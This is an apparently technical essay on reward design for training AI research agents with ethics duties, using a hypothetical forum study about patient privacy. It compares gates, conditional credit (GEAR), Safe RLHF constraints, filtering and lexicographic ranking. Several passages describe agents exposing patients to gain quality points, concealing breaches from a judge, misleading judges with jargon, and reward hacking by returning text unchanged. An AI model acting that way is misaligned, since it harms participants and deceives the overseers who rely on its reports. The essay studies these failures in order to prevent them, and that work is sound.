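$G_j$ is the set of criteria in group $j$, and $W_j$ is the number of points the group is worth. *VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (2026), a scheme for evaluating visual artifacts, uses this product and divides 50 points equally among the groups. With ten groups, an artifact loses 5 points for each group it fails, however many items the group contains. A designer can therefore add items to one group without reducing the other groups' share of the points, which is not possible with an ordinary sum. Good performance can still offset failed groups, because the scheme then adds or subtracts up to 50 points for how well the artifact performs.

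The obvious group for the forum study contains all the ethics criteria. Suppose consent wording, the ethics statement and identity protection form one all-or-nothing group worth 7 points. B exposes the patients, so it loses the 3 points it had earned for its two documents and falls to 11. A lacks those documents, so it loses the 4 points it had earned for protecting the patients and falls to 8. B's lead grows from 2 points to 3.

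The group penalizes missing paperwork as heavily as the violation. It also gives an agent a reason to neglect the patients. An agent with no steps left for the consent wording earns nothing for protecting identities, so it would do better to spend the ten steps that protection takes on research quality. Groups should therefore never mix grades of seriousness. A missing ethics statement belongs in the lowest of the three grades, and a published list of usernames belongs in the highest.

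Grouping works better for the parts of one duty. Usernames, searchable quotations and private messages can each identify a patient, so removing only the usernames does not protect patients who can be found by searching for their quotations. A run that did this would earn part of the 4 points if the items were separate, but none if they were grouped, because it has to deal with all three. B would still score 14, because the points for documents are outside the group. That may be one reason grouping recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness in the medical training experiment.

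*From Structure to Validity* (2026) casts some doubt on the value of changing the arithmetic. It kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, varied the weights and the hierarchy used to combine them, and found no consistent improvement in evaluation. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. That is plausible for scoring existing answers, most of which have not been adapted to the rubric. In training, however, the model learns whatever the arithmetic rewards, so a weakness that rarely affects an evaluation can become common. The comparison also did not include gates.

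### Conditional credit

Run A should not lose its points for protecting the patients just because it lacks an ethics statement. The dependence should go only one way, so that the documents count if the patients are safe, and protecting the patients always counts. Conditional credit does this by multiplying each criterion by the verdicts on its prerequisites:

$$r=\sum_{k}w_k\,c_k\prod_{j\in \text{Pa}(k)}c_j$$

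$\text{Pa}(k)$ is the set of criteria that must be met before criterion $k$ earns any points. It is empty for most criteria. If consent wording and the ethics statement both depend on identity protection, B loses 3 points and falls to 11, while A stays at 12. Preregistration can still earn points unconditionally, because a plan filed before the analysis is useful to readers even if the agent mishandles the data.

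A leads by only 1 point, and a version of B with full marks for quality would score 13 and overtake it. Conditional credit therefore reduces offsetting without preventing it. It changes the agent's incentives more than that lead suggests. With 18 steps, an agent that exposes the patients would skip the two documents that earn it nothing, write the other four and spend 14 steps on quality, for 12 points. An agent that protects the patients can score 13. Exposing the patients is now the better choice only with 12 or fewer steps, whereas under the weighted sum it was better with fewer than 24.

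Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, developed a softer version called GEAR. A language model reads each rubric before training and marks which criteria depend on which others. GEAR then treats the judge's score for a criterion as the probability that the response meets it, and lowers that probability when a prerequisite is doubtful:

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \text{Pa}(i)}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

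Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, and $\hat q_i$ is the adjusted score that enters the weighted sum. The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that criterion $i$ keeps if prerequisite $j$ certainly fails. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the prerequisite determines whether criterion $i$ applies. For instance, a penalty for omitting a medical caution makes sense only if the response gives medical advice.

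In the forum study, if the judge is certain that B exposed the patients, a weak prerequisite cuts B's 3 conditional points to 1.8, for a total score of 12.8. A strong prerequisite cuts them to 0.6, for a total of 11.6. B still beats A with the weak prerequisite, so a designer who wants patient protection to come first would need the strong one or a factor of zero.

GEAR's partial credit helps when the judge is uncertain. Suppose the judge assigns a 45% probability that a careful run protected everyone. An all-or-nothing rule with a 50% cut-off would remove all 3 points for the two documents, while GEAR with a strong prerequisite would leave 1.68.

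Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks, three times for each reward. All versions used the same criteria and judge. The table shows average scores across the three benchmarks.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| All-or-nothing prerequisites | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Prerequisites written into the criteria, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
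| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

All-or-nothing prerequisites did worse than ignoring the dependencies between criteria. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a noisy judge, whose mistakes remove valid credit. Rewording the criteria alone gave about half of GEAR's gain. A designer could try this without new software, for example by changing "includes an ethics statement" to "includes an ethics statement, and nobody can identify a patient from the data file".

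The gain came from real dependencies between criteria. When the researchers kept the number of links but rearranged them at random, Qwen's average fell to 65.6, slightly below the weighted sum. Raising the suppression strength to four times the default further reduced undeserved credit but lowered Qwen's average from 72.6 to 68.0.

Lv and colleagues also checked directly where the credit went in 300 human-labelled cases. GEAR cut the average credit awarded despite a failed prerequisite from 0.082 of the available score to 0.010. When the prerequisite held, GEAR kept 65% of the credit that depended on it, compared with 23% for all-or-nothing prerequisites. GEAR did much worse on a larger, automatic check, where it kept only 27% of such credit. Discarding so much deserved credit could discourage an agent from writing useful documents.

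These results are weaker evidence about conduct than the size of the gains suggests. The main measure is a rubric score, and the medical experiments described earlier showed that rubric coverage can rise while the advice gets worse. In a blind comparison, people preferred GEAR's answers in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not their medical accuracy. GEAR also cannot add missing criteria, such as a rule about contacting patients, which the forum rubric lacks.

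The rules can work together in the forum study. A gate would apply only to a serious breach, such as publishing the usernames. A run with a recoverable lapse, such as leaving the named file in an open folder that nobody visited, would lose the 4 points for protection and the 3 conditional points. An otherwise perfect copy of run C would score 10, below A's 12 but well above zero. A run with a missing document would lose only the points for that document.

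### The minimum and the geometric mean

Some rules limit offsetting without singling out any criterion. One uses the lowest score on any criterion as the score for the whole run. Another uses the weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together:

$$r=\prod_{k}s_k^{\,w_k/W}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, from 0 to 1, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. If the judge marks each document as present or absent, both rules give A and B a score of zero. Like the badly chosen group, they then wrongly treat a missing ethics statement the same as an exposed patient.

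With graded scores, the geometric mean penalizes a weak criterion more steeply as its score approaches zero. In the forum rubric, protection has a fifth of the weight. If the judge scores it by the share of patients who remain anonymous, exposing half of them lowers the total by 13%, exposing nine in ten lowers it by 37%, and exposing everyone lowers it to zero. Exposing one patient in 400 lowers the total by only about 0.05%, which is too little to deter almost anyone.

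The minimum is hardly a stronger deterrent, because exposing one patient in 400 leaves protection at 0.9975 and lowers the run's score by at most 0.0025. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the minimum did about as badly as the veto. They prefer to keep the sum and, like *MetaRubric*, move weight away from criteria the model already meets. Their reweighting beat the better of the two fixed sums by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average. The reweighting would need an exception for duties to participants, because with their settings, a criterion the model satisfies at 90% gets roughly 1/25 as much emphasis as an equally important one at 50%. An agent that protected patients in most runs would therefore have little incentive to protect them in the rest.

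### False alarms

Gates make the judge's mistakes expensive. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of careful runs on a gated criterion, and its errors on different criteria are independent, then $n$ gates zero this share of clean runs:

$$1-0.95^n$$

One gate zeroes C's score 5% of the time, three gates 14% of the time and ten gates 40% of the time. With ten gates, C's expected score would fall from 17 to about 10, so a developer choosing between agents could easily reject the careful one.

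Yu and colleagues' figures suggest that a 5% error rate is realistic for a good judge and optimistic for an untrained one. Their judge was right on 71.7% of criteria before special training and 95.0% afterwards. After training, it got every criterion right for 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each. If its errors were independent, that share would have been about 85%, so the mistakes were slightly clustered, and ten real gates might give a score of zero to somewhat fewer than 40% of clean runs. The figures come from questions about images and count missed failures as well as false alarms.

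The simplest remedy is to have few gates. Most ethics criteria, including all six presence criteria in the forum rubric, can be worth ordinary points. A gate makes sense for a breach that nobody can undo and that a judge can recognize reliably.

A second check can also confirm a failure before the gate zeroes the score. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will wrongly fail a clean run 0.25% of the time, and ten such gates will zero about 2.5% of clean runs. Requiring both checks to agree also misses more violations, since two checks that each catch 83% of violations will both catch only 69%. Asking the same model twice may produce the same mistake twice, so the second check should use different evidence. For usernames, a program that searches the file would be a better second check than another language model reading the report.

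### Groups with nothing to learn from

GRPO learns from differences in score between runs in a group, so it learns nothing when they all score zero. If one run in ten passes the gate, a group of eight has no passing run 43% of the time, and if one in a hundred passes, this rises to 92%. The weighted sum would still let the agent learn about research quality from those groups.

The gate does not reduce learning about protection itself, however, because a criterion that every run fails has no effect on training under the sum either. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a veto on errors such as hallucinated details with a method that compares runs separately on each criterion, and it also gets no training signal from a criterion when all the runs have the same result.

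Multiplying a failing run's score by 0.1 instead of zero ranks runs that expose the patients below runs that protect them, but this only helps when a group contains both. B would get 1.4, and no run that exposes the patients could score more than 1.6, while protecting them earns at least 4. If every run in a group exposes them, the smaller scores make no difference, because GRPO divides by their spread. Training would reinforce the best of those runs just as strongly as under the plain sum, including whatever the agent did with the usernames. With a hard gate, the agent would learn nothing from that group, which is better than learning to write a more polished study that exposes people.

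The better remedy is to make sure some runs pass. Developers could first train the agent on examples of careful runs, or begin with easier tasks and more generous step limits. They could also give partial credit for recoverable lapses, so that an agent that protects most of the data scores higher than one that ignores the duty to protect it.

A gate can also make it harder for training to distinguish among careful runs. If three of them score 17, 15 and 13, their advantages range from about +1.2 to −1.2. Add a run that the gate has zeroed, and all three have positive advantages, from about +0.9 down to +0.3. Training then reinforces even the weakest of the three, and the gap between it and the best shrinks to a quarter of what it was. This effect matters most when violations are common and fades as the agent learns to pass the gate.

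### Concealment and disclosure

Under the weighted sum, an agent that has exposed the patients gains 4 points by hiding the exposure, because B's score rises from 14 to 18. Under the gate, it gains 18 points, because the score rises from 0. If hiding the exposure took so much work that the agent lost 6 points of quality, it would end up with 12 points. That is less than the 14 it would get under the sum by leaving the evidence in place, but more than the 0 it would get under the gate.

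Concealment can work even on a well-trained judge. Yu and colleagues tested theirs on responses that contained deliberate failures. It gave undeserved credit on 5.6% of the relevant criteria when responses were wrong but plausible, and on 18.0% when they were designed to mislead it. Some of the misleading responses replaced the answer with authoritative jargon, and others buried it in unnecessary mathematics. In one, a long passage of calculus about the prices of six books never stated which was cheapest, yet a language-model judge gave it full credit. Checking extracted answers with a program reduced the rate for misleading responses only slightly, from 21.2% to 18.0%.

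Nobody in these experiments measured whether a gate makes a model hide more, so the size of the effect is unknown. The incentive is clear enough to design against, and for recoverable lapses the designer can do so by rewarding disclosure. Suppose an agent uploads the named file, notices within minutes and replaces it with a properly anonymized one, and the access log shows that nobody opened the original. If it says nothing, it scores 17 unless an audit finds the lapse, in which case the concealment triggers the gate. If it reports the lapse and loses $x$ points, disclosure is the better choice when

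$$17-x>17(1-d)$$

where $d$ is the chance that the audit finds a concealed lapse. With a 28% chance, which auditing one run in three might provide, $x$ must be below about 4.8. The 7-point loss suggested above for a recoverable lapse is therefore too large. Restoring the 3 conditional points to agents that report the lapse would reduce the loss to 4 and make honesty pay.

The discount should apply only if the agent has also repaired the lapse. Skipping protection saves ten steps, enough to earn 5 points of quality. Without the repair requirement, an agent could expose the patients, admit it, lose 4 points and still gain 1 point overall. An agent that repairs the file has to use those ten steps anyway.

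Getting an agent to report a serious breach is harder. If disclosure cancelled the gate, an agent could publish the usernames, confess and keep most of its points, but if a disclosed breach still scores zero, the agent has a strong incentive to stay silent. A designer could give concealed breaches a negative score, but with a 28% chance of detection, that score would have to be below −46 to make silence the worse choice. A score that low would make the differences among the other runs in its group negligible. Points alone are therefore unlikely to make an agent report a serious breach, and the judge will have to find it in records that the agent cannot edit.

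## Keeping ethics requirements outside the score

Even with a gate, the agent's score includes points for paperwork. A designer can instead score only research quality and decide on ethics separately. In the forum study, run B, which publishes the usernames, would then rank first with 6 points out of 8, ahead of runs A and C with 5 each. The designer has to prevent that through the ethics decision, by rejecting runs before anyone compares their quality, limiting how often the agent commits violations, or always comparing runs on ethics first and quality second.

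### Rejecting runs before comparing quality

Filtering is simplest when a developer is choosing among finished runs. The developer discards B regardless of its documents and compares A with C on quality.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) filtered groups of answers during training with yes/no criteria that added no points to the reward. The main reward, R3, measures how likely the model's reasoning makes a good reference answer, giving more weight to the words whose likelihood depends most on the reasoning. A reference copy of the model wrote a few criteria for each task. If a group of answers did too badly on them, training skipped the group and returned to the task later.

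The researchers compared this with averaging R3 and a rubric score. The table shows how often the trained model's answer beat the untrained model's on two of their tasks, revising paragraphs of scientific papers and answering medical questions. A figure of 50% means no improvement.

| Training reward | Scientific revision | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score alone | 55.9% | 53.4% |
| R3 alone | 57.8% | 54.2% |
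| R3 and rubric score, averaged | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| R3 with the rubric as a filter | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| R3 with the rubric filter and a filter for uninformative tasks | 63.7% | 57.6% |

Averaging the two rewards did worse than using either one alone, while filtering did better than both. On the revision task, a model trained on R3 alone sometimes learned to return the paragraph unchanged, which still earned a high reward. Averaging in the rubric score did not stop this, but the filter did, because it skipped groups in which no answer made a real revision.

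The two versions may have differed in more than how the researchers used the rubric. They describe the verdicts as identical in both, but elsewhere they say the filter used the model's own yes/no criteria, while the rubric score used graded criteria written by GPT-5.

Training also raised the share of criteria the filtered model met on new tasks, from 46.2% to 81.4% for revision and from 51.7% to 77.6% for medicine. Some of this gain may come from R3, because it favours reasoning that leads towards a reference answer, and the reference answers already met every criterion.

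None of the criteria concerned ethics, and the filter would be too lenient to enforce a duty to participants. It accepts a group if every criterion is met by at least one answer and each answer in the top quarter on R3 meets at least 60% of the criteria. Suppose a group in the forum study contains one C and seven Bs, and the criteria are identity protection and the six documents. C meets the protection criterion and each B meets the other six, so the group passes. Training then compares the runs on quality, where each B has an advantage of about +0.4 and C has −2.6, so it would push the agent away from the only run that protected the patients.

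The filter should therefore reject each violating run separately. This keeps training from reinforcing the exposure but does little to discourage it, because GRPO then compares the accepted runs only with one another, and their advantages average zero. A developer can discourage the exposure more by also training the agent to imitate the accepted runs. If one run in ten passes, each example to imitate takes about ten attempts.

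### Limiting the rate of violations

Constrained training aims for the highest average quality that keeps violations below a set rate:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[q]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[v]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $q$ is a run's quality score, and $v$ is 1 if the run contains a serious violation and 0 if not. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over runs, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest violation rate the developer allows.

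*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for language models trained on human preferences. The researchers collected separate ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a separate model to predict each. Separating the questions made the raters more consistent, with agreement of 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference.

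Training alternates between two steps. Adapted to the forum study, the first step improves the agent using this score for each run:

$$r=\frac{q-\lambda v}{1+\lambda}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is the number of quality points a violation costs, and dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the size of the updates under control. The second step adjusts the penalty:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k(\bar v_k-\varepsilon)$$

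$\bar v_k$ is the recent violation rate, and $\alpha$ controls how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises when the rate is above the limit and falls when it is below.

The agent is still maximizing a weighted sum, though. With 18 steps and no points for documents, it can earn 8 points for quality if it exposes the patients and 4 if it protects them, so exposing them scores higher until $\lambda$ exceeds 4. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 1, $\alpha$ is 0.04, the limit is 1% and half the runs expose patients. The first update raises $\lambda$ to about 1.02, and $\lambda$ passes 4 after about 40 updates. With eight runs per update, around 160 runs would expose patients before then. That many exposures might be acceptable in a simulation, but not on a real forum.

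#### What an average allows

A 1% limit would also allow 100 serious violations in 10,000 runs. A run that exposes one patient counts the same as a run that exposes 400, unless the developer sets separate limits for different degrees of harm.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to be harmless. They replaced this with a limit on average harm because it is difficult to guarantee the safety of every possible response. Their measure of harm also falls below zero for harmless responses, so very safe responses can offset a dangerous one. In the last two rounds of training, the average had to be −3 or lower. Nine responses at −4 and one at +6 would meet that limit exactly. Scoring each run as 0 or 1 avoids this problem because a clean run can no longer offset a violation in another run.

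Over three rounds, the approach nevertheless reduced the share of answers that human raters considered harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness improved. The rising penalty explains only part of this change, because each round also used new human ratings, and the last two added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. In a more direct comparison, Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty, according to GPT-4's judgements.

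The limit applies only to the harm the judge detects. In the final round, Dai and colleagues' model for predicting harm classified about 86% of test responses correctly, so the average could meet the limit even if many responses were harmful. Their experiments also used single answers in conversation. Privacy violations were one of the 14 categories of harm, but the model being trained had no data files to publish.

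Later methods address some of these weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, and aims to provide one with high confidence. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each response separately, which better suits a duty owed to a particular person. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing penalty with a fixed one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against harm as the model generates each answer.

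*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses harm during training by requiring every version of the model that runs, including experimental variants, to meet all the limits. That would rule out a long period in which half the runs expose patients. But a version can meet a limit on average and still occasionally produce a serious violation.

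### Putting violations first in every comparison

A dictionary orders words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters match. A lexicographic rule treats violations and quality the same way. Run $i$ ranks above run $j$ if

$$v_i<v_j\quad\text{or}\quad(v_i=v_j\ \text{and}\ q_i>q_j)$$

B now ranks below A and C, however good its research is. The designer doesn't have to decide how much research quality would make up for a loss of privacy. If there are several duties, the designer still has to rank them, but no longer needs weights that double with each one.

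Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed training algorithms for this kind of ordering in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The agent maximizes the first reward, then the second without giving up any of the first, and so on. They proved that the algorithms converge on behaviour that is optimal in this sense and used them to impose safety constraints on an agent. This supports the general method, but they did not test language models on research ethics.

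A strict order works badly when the first measure is too fine-grained. If the judge gives one run 0.97 for privacy and another 0.96, the first ranks higher regardless of quality, even though the difference may be noise. The first comparison should therefore use broad categories, such as whether the run committed a serious breach.

The same problem arises when a developer compares agents over many runs. An agent that exposes a patient once in 10,000 runs ranks below one that never collects posts and so does no research. The developer could treat all rates below 0.1% as equal, but this again permits some violations.

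The three approaches also differ when GRPO compares runs within a group:

| Approach | Some runs expose patients | Every run exposes patients |
|---|---|---|
| Reject each violating run | Training compares only the careful runs | Training skips the group |
| Adjust a penalty | Careful runs do better only if the penalty exceeds the gain from exposure | Training favours the best research, and the penalty rises for later groups |
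| Rank violations first | Every careful run ranks above every violating run | Training favours the best research |

Combining filtering with the priority order would avoid the worst entries. Training could skip groups with no careful run, as it does under a gate, then rank the runs in the remaining groups by violations before anything else.

### How research funders handle the two decisions

Research funders also have to consider both scientific quality and the protection of participants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, only partly separates the two. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, reviewers score a project's importance and its rigour from 1 to 9, and judge whether the team has sufficient expertise and resources. They do not score the protection of participants separately, but NIH's *Human Subjects in Peer Review*, updated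 in August 2026, confirms that they must consider it when they set the overall impact score. Strong science could still make up for weak protections in that score.

NIH's *Guidelines for Reviewers* (2019) also tells reviewers to rate the protections separately as acceptable or unacceptable, and to explain an unacceptable rating. In an older list of codes from NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, applications with concerns about protections received code 44, which meant that NIH could not process the award. According to Klugman, in *Insider Report*, NIH retired that code in February 2018. A memo to staff said that these applications would instead receive code 48, which allows an award but requires terms restricting all research on human subjects.

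NIH can therefore fund a project that has an unresolved concern while stopping the part that puts people at risk, and a high impact score does not remove that restriction. NIAID's *Human Subjects Warning* still says that NIH may restrict or bar an award until applicants resolve the problem, though the page carries a notice that some of the institute's web content is not regularly updated.

Approval by an ethics committee is much closer to a pure entry condition. Under NIH's *Human Subjects Protections*, researchers may not begin non-exempt NIH-funded research on people without it, and conditional approval is not enough. Grant holders also cannot spend federal funds on that research before approval. Applicants may obtain approval after reviewers have scored the project, so it need not affect the score. The committee has its own requirements, which a project must meet regardless of its scientific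 merit.

The score alone does not determine funding either. Cobb (2026) explains in *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* that NIH has moved away from score-based funding cut-offs and now weighs peer review results alongside its priorities and budgets. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, also has an ethics appraisal separate from its evaluation of scientific merit.

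The software that runs an AI agent could apply a restriction like NIH's on research with people. It could let the agent read papers and write analysis code but withhold the tools for contacting participants or publishing data. A check after the run can't provide this safeguard. In the forum study, the publishing tool would stay locked until a separate program had searched the data file for usernames and traceable quotations.

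### Where the paperwork belongs

If ethics is outside the score, the six documents should not earn points for research quality either. Some can serve as conditions the agent must meet before it proceeds. For example, the outcome data could stay locked until the agent files its preregistration and the registry confirms the time. This also prevents the agent from secretly trying an analysis on those data before registering it. In the student survey, the software could show the questions only to students who had seen the consent form and recorded their agreement to take part.

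Too many entry conditions could make careful research impossible. In the forum study, the six documents take six steps and protecting identities takes ten, so an agent limited to 15 steps could not complete both. Requiring only the preregistration and consent wording would leave three steps for research. A developer who requires all six documents would need to allow more than 16 steps for the agent to do any research.

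Other documents are more useful as evidence. An ethics statement might promise that the agent will delete usernames before sharing the file, which the judge can check against the file and the log. If the agent didn't delete them, the statement helps to establish the violation. The statement adds no points if the agent did, because the agent owed that to the patients anyway.

This gives the agent an incentive to write boilerplate, since a vague promise is harder to break. The entry condition should therefore require specific commitments about who can see the data, what the agent will publish and when it will delete the original file. A short form could collect these commitments, and the software could enforce some of them automatically, for example by deleting the file on the promised date.

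Removing points for ethics requirements also removes the reward for unusually careful paperwork. An agent may write the shortest consent form that meets the condition, even when a clearer one would help participants. If clarity matters, the developer can test whether participants understood the form and include the result in the ethics decision. Giving points for a longer form would again reward boilerplate.

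### Empty checks and unforeseen violations

A separate ethics check can become as much of a formality as an ethics statement. The Zurich researchers had committee approval, but the university said the committee's advice was not legally binding. Klugman worried that ethics checks at NIH would weaken in a similar way, because its central grants office would no longer help resolve reviewers' concerns. A scientific reviewer might notice a danger that the local ethics committee lacked the expertise to see. Three review-panel members whom Klugman contacted had not heard about the NIH change.

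NIH replied that it would still require committee approval and that its staff would still consider reviewers' concerns. Klugman also thought the change was unlikely to lead to funding for dangerous research. So the episode is evidence that an agency can remove one layer of checking with little notice, but not that participants were harmed as a result.

An automated filter can weaken without any change in policy. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on revision and medicine, the filter rejected fewer groups as training went on. The higher win rates suggest the answers improved, but a falling rejection rate alone could also mean that a model has learned to get bad answers past the judge.

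A developer can find out by repeating the editing test throughout training, placing runs with restored usernames among those awaiting review. If the filter catches all of 100 planted violations, its miss rate for violations of that kind is probably below 3%. If it starts to miss them, the developer should pause training until the filter works again. The planted cases should include other kinds of violation too.

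The other difficulty is that nobody can list every violation in advance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics written by people are inherently incomplete, because new failures emerge during training. For example, a filter that checks only for identifying details would pass a run that contacts patients against the forum's rules. A developer may then trust that run more than one that scored well under an ordinary rubric, because it seems to have ethical clearance.

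Dai and colleagues partly addressed this problem. From the second round onwards, researchers tried to provoke harmful responses and added the successful prompts to the training set. For a research agent, testers could look for runs that satisfy every item on the list but still wrong someone. The testers should include people who know the setting, such as forum moderators, who would recognize a breach of the community's rules sooner than a programmer.

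The filter could also include a general question, such as "Did the agent wrong anyone in a way the other items do not cover?" If the judge answers yes, it would be better to pause the run before it contacts anyone or publishes anything, and have a person examine it, than to reject it automatically. A judge that applied the question as strictly as the broad appropriateness criterion was applied in the medical experiment could reject half of all runs.

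When that person finds a new kind of violation, the developer should add it to the list and check the logs of earlier runs for it. Some runs with that violation may have passed under the old list and shaped the agent's behaviour. Correcting the list will not undo that training, so the developer may have to return to an earlier copy of the agent and retrain it without those runs.
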